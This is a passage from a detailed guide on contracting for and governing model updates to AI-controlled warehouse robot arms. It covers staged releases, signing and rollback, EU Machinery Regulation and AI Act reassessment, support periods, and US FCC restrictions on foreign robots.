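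A Waymo update meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses raises a similar doubt. Waymo installed it across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after it.

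Waymo develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it can restrict the fleet within hours without asking anyone. In the warehouse, three firms share those roles. The United States has no equivalent recall system for warehouse robots, so the contract has to require free repairs, notices and a count of repaired machines.

### Getting one arm ready

The integrator should sign every package. It computes a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key, and each arm uses the matching public key to check that the files came from the integrator and haven't changed since. NVIDIA's signature on the base model wouldn't be enough, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Checking a signature also doesn't test how well a model performs, so an arm will install a correctly signed model even if that model drops heavy boxes.

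The warehouse can add its own signature. If the arms accept new weights only when both firms have signed them, the warehouse's right to refuse an update no longer depends on someone reading an email in time. The warehouse then has to keep its signing key secure and name a deputy who can sign when the usual person is on holiday.

An arm can download the files while it works, but it should switch to them only in a safe state. For these arms, that means the gripper is empty, the arm is folded, the wheels are locked, the battery has enough charge to install the update and reverse it, and nobody is within reach. An arm that restarts with a 12-kilogram box in its gripper may drop it.

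The arm needs enough storage for two complete versions of the model. It writes the new one alongside the old one, checks the new version's fingerprint, and then switches to it. If the new version doesn't start properly, the arm automatically goes back to the old one. Before the arm returns to work, a technician checks the protective stop and runs a few picks with empty crates.

### A staged release in the warehouse

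Suppose the integrator delivers the retrained model that handles clear plastic bottles. Under the example deadlines, the warehouse has 30 days to validate and install it. The arms normally fail on 5 percent of items.

| Days | Arms on the new model | Ordinary tasks in this stage | Stop if failures in one day reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 4, for the agreed tests | None | The agreed pass marks apply |
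| 8–12 | 4 | 10,000 | 130 |
| 13–17 | 12 | 30,000 | 350 |
| From day 18 | 40 | 20,000 a day | 1,100 |

The four arms handle 2,000 items a day and normally fail on about 100 of them. Chance alone would push that to 130 or more only about once in 560 days. If the new model's failure rate were 7 percent, the alarm would have about an 80 percent chance of sounding on the first day. A delivery of damp boxes could also set it off, so the shift leader stops the release and then checks whether the arms on the old model are also failing more than usual.

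Some events should stop the release the first time they happen. If an arm with the new model touches a person, enters a reserved space, or needs the protective stop to avoid someone, every arm with that model stops. Any arm whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved version also stops.

Staging an update limits the damage between the first failure and the moment somebody acts. The update in the testing example, which made the arms worse with heavy boxes, would cause 170 extra failures a day with those boxes on all 40 arms but only 17 on four. The supervisor would also have only four arms to restore. However, staging doesn't make a fault easier to notice, since a rare fault would show up ten times as fast on 40 arms as on four.

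A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 63 percent chance of appearing by day 12 and a 98 percent chance by day 17. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a one-in-three chance of appearing before the full release and will then appear about every five days, so the counting has to continue after day 18.

The first four arms would be safest in an aisle that people seldom enter, but if that aisle holds only small cartons, the warehouse will learn little from the trial about how the new model handles bottles and heavy boxes. The warehouse could use the quiet aisle and send it the normal mix of goods. Staff also need to know which arms are running the new model, and a coloured light on each arm would be enough to show them.

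For a flaw that could seriously injure someone, the 14-day limit leaves less time for testing. After a week of tests, the warehouse could spend two days running the update on four arms and two more running it on 12. The arms would complete 16,000 ordinary tasks in those four days, with an 80 percent chance of revealing the one-in-10,000 fault. If the warehouse wants more evidence, it can keep the arms under temporary protection and take longer.

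An integrator using a hosted planner can stage a release only while the vendor offers both the old and new versions. In a fleet of 40 arms, the integrator can send requests from four arms to the new model and the rest to the old one. If the vendor rerouted the requests, all 40 arms would switch at once.

### Going back, and knowing what ran when

Returning to the previous version should take minutes, and the integrator should practise it on one arm before each release. If the update changed the camera's calibration or the way the arm stores its maps, the integrator has to restore the old settings along with the old model.

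Allowing robots to return to older versions creates a security risk, because an attacker who can't forge an update may instead try to install an old, correctly signed one that has a known flaw. Robots can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one they have, but then they can't roll back. It is better to give them a signed list of permitted versions. The integrator removes a version from the list when its flaw poses a greater risk than being unable to return to it, and tells the warehouse first.

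The record should show when each version started and stopped controlling each arm. The release date isn't enough, because an arm may download a new version hours before switching to it. If arm 17 downloads the new model at 2:00, drops a box at 5:50 and switches models at 6:10, the old model was in control when the box fell. Each entry should also include the fingerprints of the weights and the surrounding software, the name of any hosted planner, the speed and area limits in force, and the person who approved the change. The warehouse should keep its own copy away from the arms, because a collision can destroy an arm's computer and the integrator has an interest in the outcome of any investigation.

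These records also help determine which robots a recall covers. Waymo identified the vehicles with the construction-zone defect partly from its data on the software in each. The warehouse is most likely to miss an arm that returns from a month's repair with a version the other arms no longer use. That arm should have to report its fingerprint, and get the current version if necessary, before it can start work.

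### Who may force an update

Intrinsic's standard terms let it push a critical update to a customer's robots after 15 days, and there are serious reasons for giving a vendor this power. The vendor may know of an attack that the customer hasn't heard of, and it can see injuries at other sites. Some customers will ignore every notice, and a hijacked robot can endanger people who never agreed to the delay, including those at a neighbouring firm if the attack spreads.

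Deployers have their own duty, because employers in the EU and the United States must keep their workplaces safe and can't hand that responsibility to a software supplier. A vendor updating a warehouse's robot arms doesn't know when a mechanic is inside the barrier, or where staff have learned to stand to avoid the arms. If the update changes how the arms move, the warehouse's risk assessment and staff training may both be wrong.

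Much of this disagreement goes away if the contract separates stopping the arms, installing software and putting the arms back to work.

| Action | Ordinary update | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the arms or apply a limit tried before delivery | The warehouse | The vendor, the integrator or the warehouse |
| Install software | The integrator, with the warehouse's consent | The integrator, on stopped arms, if the weights and movements stay the same |
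| Return the arms to work | The warehouse | The warehouse |

An emergency would mean that someone is exploiting a flaw in the arms' software, or that an arm with the same version has injured a person or would have done so without its protective stop. Whoever orders the stop must telephone the shift leader at once and send the evidence within 24 hours. The warehouse can restart the arms once an agreed temporary protection is in place, or if no evidence arrives within the 24 hours. New weights need the warehouse's signature even in an emergency. If the warehouse refuses to sign, the arms stay stopped or restricted, which costs it money but doesn't expose its staff to a model that nobody has tested there.

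A stopped robot can still be dangerous. An arm might halt across a fire exit or with a crate over someone's head, and the danger would be greater with a robot carrying medicine in a hospital. The remote command should therefore make the arm put down its load and park in a place the parties have chosen, while the protective stop continues to deal with immediate danger. For robots that people depend on, the parties may have to choose a reduced service instead of a stop.

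Remote stopping also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals the vendor's signing key could halt every customer's fleet. The arms should therefore accept only a short list of signed remote commands, none of which can raise a speed, enlarge a work area or start any movement except parking. A thief could still close the warehouse for a morning, until staff disconnected the arms from the vendor and restarted them on site.

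## When an updated robot must be assessed again

The warehouse decides whether an updated arm goes back to work, but its approval doesn't determine whether the arm is still legally the machine that was assessed before delivery. In the EU, a large enough change requires a new assessment, and whoever made the change may take on the manufacturer's duties. A carmaker that is unsure about an update can ask its approval authority, but most robots have no such authority, so the firms must judge for themselves.

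### The Machinery Regulation's test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires the manufacturer to complete a conformity assessment before selling a machine. The manufacturer must assess and reduce the machine's risks, collect the evidence in a technical file, declare that the machine meets the safety requirements and attach the CE mark. For most machines, including ordinary robot arms, the manufacturer does this without an outside inspector. Assessing the warehouse's arms again would therefore normally mean that the integrator repeats its own work.

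A new assessment is due after a "substantial modification". Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. Dealing with that risk requires new guards or protective devices that mean altering the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

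The word "digitally" means that model updates can count as substantial modifications, but the fourth condition will exclude most of them. An update that makes a robot arm more dangerous is not a substantial modification if nobody needs to add a protective device to address the danger.

This test is narrower than the one the European Commission first proposed. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* reproduces the 2021 draft, which based the test on how a change affected compliance with the safety requirements and did not mention guards. This test is still clearer than the old directive, under which manufacturers, integrators and safety experts in each country had to decide for themselves which changes called for a new CE mark, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

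The second condition gives the integrator a good reason to plan ahead. If its original risk assessment covers retraining for new items within the same load, speed and work area, later retraining of that kind is a planned change. A sentence such as "we may update the software" probably doesn't make a later update a planned change, because nobody can assess the risk of an unspecified update. The warehouse's lists of permitted changes would be a better starting point, provided the integrator copies them into the technical file and assesses each kind of change before delivery.

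It is unclear how much detail a plan needs. The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. An expert group endorsed its first four chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. One covers software corruption and control systems, but none covers substantial modification. Meanwhile, the integrator should record why it decided that an update was or wasn't substantial. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch industry association FME, also stresses documenting such decisions thoroughly.

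### Who becomes the manufacturer

Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer. They must assess the modified machine, declare on their sole responsibility that it conforms, and keep the technical file for at least ten years. If the modification affects the safety of only one machine in a larger assembly, these duties cover only that machine.

If the warehouse's engineers fine-tune the model and teach the arms to hand parts to people, the warehouse could count as the manufacturer of its 40 robots. The exemption for people who modify a machine for their own use covers only non-professionals. The rule is stricter for dealers, which count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect compliance.

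Remote updates make it harder to identify which firm is responsible. If a vendor pushes new software to a warehouse's robot arms without the warehouse's consent, the vendor has arguably modified them. It will probably reply that it only supplied a component and that the integrator chose to build a robot around it. The contract should name the firm that will assess each kind of update. This won't bind the authorities, but it will prevent each firm from assuming that another has done the assessment.

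Dealers may keep selling robot arms that a manufacturer placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. If someone substantially modifies such an arm after that date, the new assessment will probably have to follow the Regulation.

### When the model itself is the protection

The Regulation is stricter about machine learning that performs a safety function. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. To assess these systems, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to examine products. If the system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system.

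The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could exclude a model with frozen weights, because it doesn't change between updates, or it could cover any behaviour that a machine learned from data. The Commission's guide may settle this, but IBF Solutions reports that the group writing it had not agreed on its AI chapter by October. A warehouse that relied on Gemini Robotics ER 2 to stop its robot arms when people are near should therefore plan for an outside examination, possibly after every model update. It would avoid this uncertainty by using a conventional scanner and stop instead.

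Some manufacturers already hold certificates under the old directive. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), these certificates remain valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements. An integrator facing an outside examination could ask for it to be limited in the same way, so that a software change doesn't lead to a reassessment of the arm's motors and brakes.

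The Regulation also requires a machine to be able to show which software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to its software. Its control system must log every version of safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each entry for five years from the upload.

The warehouse can't rely on this log alone. The five-year rule covers "safety software", which may not include a VLA that proposes movements while other software provides the protection. The log is also kept only to show an authority, on request, that the machine conforms, so the warehouse needs the record of model versions kept under its contract for any dispute with the integrator.

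The Regulation also requires that a machine with a self-evolving control system not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The load, speed and area limits in the warehouse's contract are a practical way to define that space, whether or not the rule covers a VLA.

Integrators don't yet have a complete set of official standards for this. In April, the European standards bodies aimed to publish EN 50742, which covers software corruption, in October 2026. Until harmonised standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

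### What the AI Act still requires of robots

The EU's AI Act originally applied to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, ended most of that overlap. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to AI in machinery, and the Commission must add the main requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring and incident reports. A manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

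The Act still applies in full to some robots. A surgical robot is a medical device, and high-risk AI in medical devices must meet the Act's requirements from 2 August 2028. If the warehouse's planner also scored human workers' performance, that use would be high-risk under the Act's employment rules from 2 December 2027, whatever machine the planner ran on.

The Act defines substantial modification more broadly, as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so an unplanned update that made a surgical robot less accurate could need a new assessment even if no guard or safety control had to change.

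For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider had planned and documented them by the first assessment. This exemption resembles the change plans for US medical devices. The Commission doesn't have to copy either rule into the Machinery Regulation, so ordinary robots will probably keep the narrower test.

The 2026 amendments also give makers a reason to delay some updates. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A surgical robot maker might therefore put off installing a useful new model because doing so would bring the whole system under the Act. A hospital should ask before buying whether the maker will do the extra compliance work when an update requires it.

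Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about a high-risk system throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission must carry these duties over to machinery, so the integrator will eventually need prompt incident data from the warehouse and answers from the model vendor.

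### The written agreement that robot buyers don't get

Article 25(4) of the AI Act comes closest to creating a legal right to the vendor's help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or other component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaches.

This duty doesn't apply to the warehouse's robot arms. Article 25 is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery, nor is it on the list that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation. The integrator will therefore be responsible for its AI without having a matching legal claim against the firm that trained it. The integrator can copy the substance of Article 25(4) into its own contract, but the vendor can refuse.

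Even where the article applies, it exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A surgical robot maker that used free and open-source motion-planning software could not demand an agreement from its developers. If the maker used a model like GR00T, whether it could demand one would depend partly on whether a model that outputs only movements is "general-purpose". It would also depend on which of the licences named for N1.7 is the right one, since NVIDIA's older licence has conditions that may stop it from counting as free and open-source.

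Under Article 25(2), if one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A vendor might word such a term like Google's ban on safety-critical uses.

### ISO 10218, US practice and humanoids

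In 2025, ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, while Part 2 is mainly for the integrator and covers the whole application, including the gripper, the load, the surroundings and the people nearby. An arm that is safe with cartons may not be safe with knives, even if its software is identical. After a change, the integrator should therefore review the risk assessment, decide which protective measures the change could affect, and validate those again. The standard has no pass mark for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so the firms have to agree on one.

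In the United States, no authority approves industrial robots before use, and the workplace safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for them. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and must follow general rules, such as those on machine guarding. The industry's voluntary standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, and a related standard, R15.08, covers mobile robots like the warehouse's. A US warehouse would therefore do much the same technical work after an update as a European one. It would not need a new CE mark, but after an accident it might have to show an inspector or a court why it believed the updated arms were safe.

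Humanoids are harder to assess because cutting the power can make them fall. A wheeled arm stays upright without power, but a walking robot needs its motors running to balance, so even stopping requires controlled movement. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology.

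A model that controls a humanoid's whole body can affect its balance. If an update makes the robot lean further when carrying a load, and the robot then needs extra measures to stay upright, the stability part of the EU test applies. Buyers of humanoids should therefore expect more updates to need a full assessment than buyers of wheeled arms.

### Three updates under the tests

The table shows how these tests apply to three updates at the warehouse, assuming the integrator had not planned any of them at the first assessment.

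| Question | Patch to the model server | New weights, same tasks | Handing items to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hazard or greater risk? | No, if the movements stay the same | Possibly, such as more dropped boxes | Yes, because people must come within reach |
| New protective device tied to the safety controls? | No | No, if the existing stop and limits are enough | Yes |
| Substantial modification of the machine? | No | Probably not | Yes |
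| Substantial under the AI Act's broader test, if it applied? | No | Yes, if compliance suffers | Yes |
| Work under ISO 10218 and in US practice | Check the change and record it | Review the risks and validate what changed | Assess and validate the new application |

The separate protective stop is the main reason why the first two updates can avoid a full reassessment. Its scanner must detect a person far enough away for the arm to halt in time. A simplified version of the calculation is

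$$S = v_p(t_r+t_s) + v_a t_r + d_s + C$$

where $v_p$ is the person's walking speed, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ the time the arm takes to stop, $v_a$ the arm's speed, $d_s$ its braking distance and $C$ a safety margin. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves at one. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, a braking distance of 0.1 metres and a margin of 0.3 metres, the scanner needs a zone of about one metre.

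The model's weights don't appear in the formula, so the integrator doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each version. This holds only if the controller enforces the speed and load limits. If new weights could drive the arm at two metres a second with the same braking, the zone would have to grow to 1.7 metres. The stop must also be independent of the model in practice. If the integrator runs the scanner's logic on the same computer as the model server, a patch that overloads the computer could delay the stop.

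New weights can be unacceptable even if they don't meet the definition of a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent anything the machine is holding from falling. An update that makes the arms drop 170 more heavy boxes a day makes them worse at meeting this requirement, even though the protective stop works perfectly. The integrator should reject the update. If it learns of the problem only after installation, it may have to correct the arms and, if they endanger people, inform the authorities.

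The third update is different because the existing stop would halt the arm before anyone could take an item from it. The integrator would have to let people into the zone and add another protection, such as sensors that stop the arm at a light touch. Connecting those sensors would alter the safety controls, so the change is substantial. If the integrator had planned handovers and assessed them before delivery, the update could be installed without a new conformity assessment, although the warehouse would still test it.

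### When the task itself is the danger

A protective stop prevents the robot's arm from hitting someone, but it protects much less against dangers from what the robot carries or leaves behind.

Suppose the integrator sells the same arm to a canteen, where an update teaches it to carry open bowls of hot soup. If a child runs up, the scanner works and the arm brakes from one metre a second in 0.2 seconds, which is a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Under a steady deceleration $a$, the surface of a liquid tilts by an angle $\theta$, where

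$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g} = \frac{5}{9.8} \approx 0.51$$

In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, the soup would rise about 4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing could carry it higher. The stop could therefore throw hot soup toward the child it was meant to protect.

Braking at one metre per second squared would reduce the rise to less than a centimetre. But the arm would then need a second and half a metre to stop. The scanner's zone would have to grow from about one metre to 2.7 metres, and people in a busy canteen would enter it so often that the arm would hardly move.

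A locked lid is a better answer, though it can lead to an odd legal result. The soup is a new hazard, but a lid doesn't alter the safety controls, so the update may not count as a substantial modification. The integrator should still reassess the whole task, because ISO 10218 covers the application and the canteen must protect people regardless. The contract can require a new assessment whenever the robot starts to handle something that could injure people without the arm touching them.

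With the lid on, later updates to the weights again mostly need ordinary testing. Without it, people's safety depends on how steadily the model moves the bowl, which any new version could change. Safety also depends on the model when an arm stacks heavy crates above head height, since a badly placed crate may fall an hour after the arm has left, and when a hospital robot could deliver the wrong medicine. If no lid, barrier or independent check can remove the danger, the integrator should treat the model as a safety function and assess each new version accordingly.

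### What the vendor has to supply

A robot maker can leave the assessment to the customer, as Boston Dynamics does in its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). The company classes the Spot Arm, which mounts on its four-legged robot, as "partly completed machinery". Customers in the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area and the UK who buy the arm agree to complete a conformity assessment for their intended applications before using it. The clause still cites the old directive.

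Boston Dynamics has a fair reason for this, since it can't know whether a customer will use the arm to open doors or to handle acid. EU law requires the maker of partly completed machinery to supply assembly instructions and a declaration of the safety requirements it has met. But in the lease, Boston Dynamics doesn't promise to help with the customer's assessment, or to supply new evidence when an update changes how the arm behaves. The lease gives customers no right to source code or design specifications. It also forbids reverse engineering, so an assessor who took the software apart to understand it could put the customer in breach.

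Makers of other robots will be less able to use this approach. Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw is already a machine. A company that sells a humanoid for picking parts therefore can't call it partly completed machinery just because the buyer hasn't installed the VLA yet.

An integrator or deployer that has to assess an update needs evidence from the firm that trained the model. In the warehouse case, for example, the vendor would owe the following package for any update that the integrator has to review or assess.

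| Item | What the vendor supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Change description | Fingerprints of both versions, the parts that changed and any change in intended use | With the release |
| Test results | The task-by-task results already required for the warehouse's own tests, with the test conditions | With the release |
| Known limits | Objects, scenes and instructions that cause failures, including faults other customers have reported | With the release, then as they emerge |
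| Access for the assessor | The exact version to test, and an engineer who can explain the results | Within 10 working days of a request |
| Answers to questions | A written answer, or a date for any new test it requires | Within 5 working days |

The vendor's results can't replace the integrator's own assessment, but the assessor can use them to decide what to test. If they show that the new version handles reflections badly, the assessor can focus on tests with shiny packaging instead of discovering the fault by chance.

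A confidentiality agreement deals with most of vendors' objection that an assessor might reveal trade secrets, and the assessor can usually test a model without seeing its training code. An authority may ask for more, because the Machinery Regulation lets it demand source code or programming logic from the technical file if it needs them to check compliance. The integrator won't have this material if the vendor never supplied it, so the vendor should promise to send it directly to the authority.

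If the integrator downloads GR00T under a standard licence, nobody is obliged to supply this package. The integrator can use the model card and published tests, but it will have to produce the rest of the evidence itself and include the cost in its price.

The parties should also agree in advance who pays for a new assessment. A sensible rule is that the firm whose decision or fault made it necessary pays. The integrator would pay if the update repairs a flaw in the arms or replaces a model that its vendor has withdrawn, and could try to recover the money from the vendor. The warehouse would pay if it asked for a new skill. If a change in the law made the assessment necessary, the two firms could split the cost equally.

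Downtime may cost more than the assessor's fee. If all 40 arms stood still, people working at 100 items an hour would need 200 hours a day to replace them. The old version should therefore keep running during the assessment whenever that is safe. If the assessor needs only four arms for four weeks, people would have to handle 2,000 items a day, which is about 560 hours of work in total. The contract should state who pays for those hours and for any extra hours if the vendor delays the assessment, for example by taking three weeks to answer a question.

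## How long support lasts and what happens when it ends

A new assessment, a week of tests and a staged release cost the same whether the approved model runs for five months or five years. The arms may last much longer than five years. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, assumes an average service life of 12 years when it estimates how many industrial robots are in operation. It gives no single figure for service robots because their lives vary too much. Some underwater robots work for more than ten years, while military ones may last only a short time. A mobile arm in a warehouse has batteries and wheels that wear out, so 12 years may be too high an estimate, but nobody has run arms on a VLA for long enough to know.

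An arm that worked for 12 years would outlive about 20 planners if each lasted seven months, roughly the life of Google's ER 1.5.

### The support period in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products placed on the market from 11 December 2027 to handle security flaws throughout a support period. The manufacturer sets the period to reflect how long it expects people to use the product, taking into account users' reasonable expectations, the product's nature and purpose, and any EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider competitors' support periods and how long suppliers support the core components. The period must be at least five years, unless the manufacturer expects the product to be used for less time, in which case it must match the expected use.

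Five years is therefore too short for an arm that people will use for 12 years. An integrator that sells the arms in January 2028 would need a good reason to end support much before 2040. It could cite the vendor's two-year support period for the base model, but that is one factor among several. At the time of purchase, the integrator must state the month and year when support will end, so the warehouse can compare offers.

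Each security update must stay available for ten years after its issue or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. If support runs from January 2028 to January 2040, an update issued in January 2029 must stay available until 2040, and one issued in January 2039 until 2049. A warehouse that takes a robot arm out of storage after support ends may therefore still be able to get old updates, but the manufacturer doesn't have to adapt them to newly found flaws.

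Software makers may fix only the latest version if users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their hardware and software. A vendor whose new base model forces the integrator to repeat the fine-tuning might not meet that condition. The rule doesn't apply yet, so this reading is untested.

The Act covers security, so the integrator could patch the model server until 2040 without ever fixing the robot's grip on bottles. The contract should set a separate end date for support of learned behaviour.

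### What version pinning preserves

A warehouse with downloaded weights can keep them indefinitely, but an arm's movements also depend on the program that runs the model, the camera settings and the graphics drivers. The integrator should save them all and keep a spare computer of the same type, because a computer bought in year eight may not run the drivers from year one. Keeping the same model version can also force the warehouse to run software with known flaws, as happened to users of GR00T N1.5 who had to stay on an old LeRobot version. The warehouse should keep the same weights but have the integrator continue to patch the software around them.

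With a hosted model, pinning means requesting an exact version by name, and it works only while the vendor runs that version. Permission to use a model commercially doesn't guarantee that the vendor will keep running it. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally limit preview products to evaluation and testing. They exempt Gemini Robotics ER 2.0 when a customer uses it on Google's enterprise platform, so a warehouse could use it there to plan real orders. But Google still classes the model as pre-release, and the exemption contains no promise about how long it will remain available.

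Even if a robot's model weights are stored on board, its maker can stop it from working by switching off the servers if the robot has to contact them, as Intrinsic's terms require every month. The warehouse can test for this before it buys by disconnecting one arm for longer than the contact period, restarting it and running it for a day. If the arm doesn't run, the contract should require a final update that removes the server check before the servers close.

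### What to ask a vendor to promise

The notice period should be long enough for the buyer to switch to a replacement model. For example, a replacement might need three weeks of fine-tuning, two weeks of changes to other software and one week of tests. Correcting a failure and repeating the tests might take four more weeks, and a staged release another ten days. The total is 80 days, assuming no other problems or holiday delays.

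Notice of a shutdown isn't enough if the replacement arrives late. A vendor could announce the shutdown six months ahead but release the new model only two weeks before it, leaving two weeks for 80 days of work. The contract therefore needs a separate overlap period, counted from the day both versions are available. These terms are examples for the warehouse.

| Promise | Hosted planner | VLA stored on the arms |
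|---|---|---|
| Minimum availability | 24 months after the warehouse starts using the version | As long as the warehouse uses the arms |
| Notice | 6 months before shutdown | 12 months before repairs end |
| Overlap | At least 90 days with both versions running | The old version stays installed until the new one passes |
| Fixes for the old version | Security flaws and risks of injury, until shutdown | The same, until the agreed support date |
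| Substitution | Requests for a withdrawn version return an error | No new weights without the warehouse's signature |

A vendor will object most strongly to fixing old versions, because fixing learned behaviour means retraining a model it wants to stop supporting. It could instead offer temporary protection or a free move to the new model, including fine-tuning and tests. That is a fair exchange if the new model passes those tests.

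Since Google is unlikely to agree to these terms for a single warehouse, the integrator's price should include keeping a tested substitute ready.

### Robots whose makers stopped supporting them

Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a talking robot for children, for about $800. In December 2024, it told owners that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. Moxie relied on a language model and other services reached through Embodied's servers, so the robot would lose its main functions when those servers shut down. Embodied could not say exactly when that would happen, and most owners could not expect a refund.

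Embodied's technical staff then prepared OpenMoxie, a free program that lets an owner run a replacement server at home. To connect to that server, the robot first needed an update that it could receive only while Embodied's own servers still worked. Owners could then keep the robot talking, but they had to maintain the server themselves and have an account with OpenAI, whose models the conversation now depended on.

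This rescue relied on the goodwill of people whose employer was closing. A contract could require the maker to do the same work in advance, so that the buyer has a tested way to switch the robot to a different server without the maker's help.

Rethink Robotics, which made the Baxter and Sawyer factory robots, closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through. The robots ran their control software on board, so they kept working after the company closed. Customers lost their source of repairs for a time, but they could decide when to replace the robots. The German HAHN Group bought Rethink's patents and software and went on to sell Sawyer.

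### The US restriction on foreign robots

A government can also interrupt support while the maker is still in business. On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on this list can't receive a new FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can sell them in the United States. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) applies the measure to robots from every foreign country, not only to Chinese humanoids.

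The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as autonomous navigation. That software includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or remotely, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Fixed industrial arms and medical robots are exempt. The warehouse's mobile arms would be covered if they were foreign-produced. Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) warns that even guided vehicles on predefined paths may be covered.

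A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that coverage depends on where the hardware is produced. A Chinese humanoid running NVIDIA's GR00T is therefore covered, while a robot that meets the US manufacturing test isn't covered just because its model is foreign.

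The FCC (2026) says in its fact sheet that the listing doesn't affect robots people have already bought, and that shops can keep importing and selling models it authorised earlier. Continued updates are less certain. Under rules in force since December 2025, equipment on the list can't use the usual procedure for changing an authorised device, so the listing by itself would have blocked even security patches for robots already in use.

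The FCC prevented this with a waiver on the same day. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows robots authorised before the listing to receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include all updates that keep a device working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with other operating systems.

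A patch for the model server clearly qualifies for the waiver, and a retrained model that stops an arm from swinging toward people very probably does. It's less clear whether an update that only teaches the arms a new task qualifies. The waiver also has no guidance on how it applies when a vendor changes a hosted planner but nothing on the robot. The maker should get the FCC's view before promising either kind of update.

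Sidley points out that the waiver does not cover hardware changes. A new version of a model may need a faster computer or a different camera, so the maker could be allowed to send the new weights but not to install the computer that runs them.

Intel, a deployer affected by the restriction, requested a waiver because it feared that its machines would not receive equipment updates (Hess, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, 2026). The FCC granted a one-year waiver on 22 October, citing possible disruption to chip manufacturing for Intel's customers (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026). Intel may keep using, servicing and modifying specified guided vehicles (EconoTimes, *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities*, 2026). This is probably the waiver that the law firm Wiley calls the first to allow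 hardware changes to an existing robot product (*Covered List Roundup*, 2026). A smaller deployer, such as a warehouse with 40 robot arms, would find it harder to argue that its repairs matter to the national economy.

The FCC has proposed making its update waivers permanent, including for what its summary calls "limited hardware" updates. But the proposal's background mentions drones and routers, not robots, and the agency asked for comments on which equipment should qualify. The permanent rules were still pending in late October. A US warehouse that buys foreign robot arms in January 2027 can therefore count on two years of lawful updates out of a possible 12.

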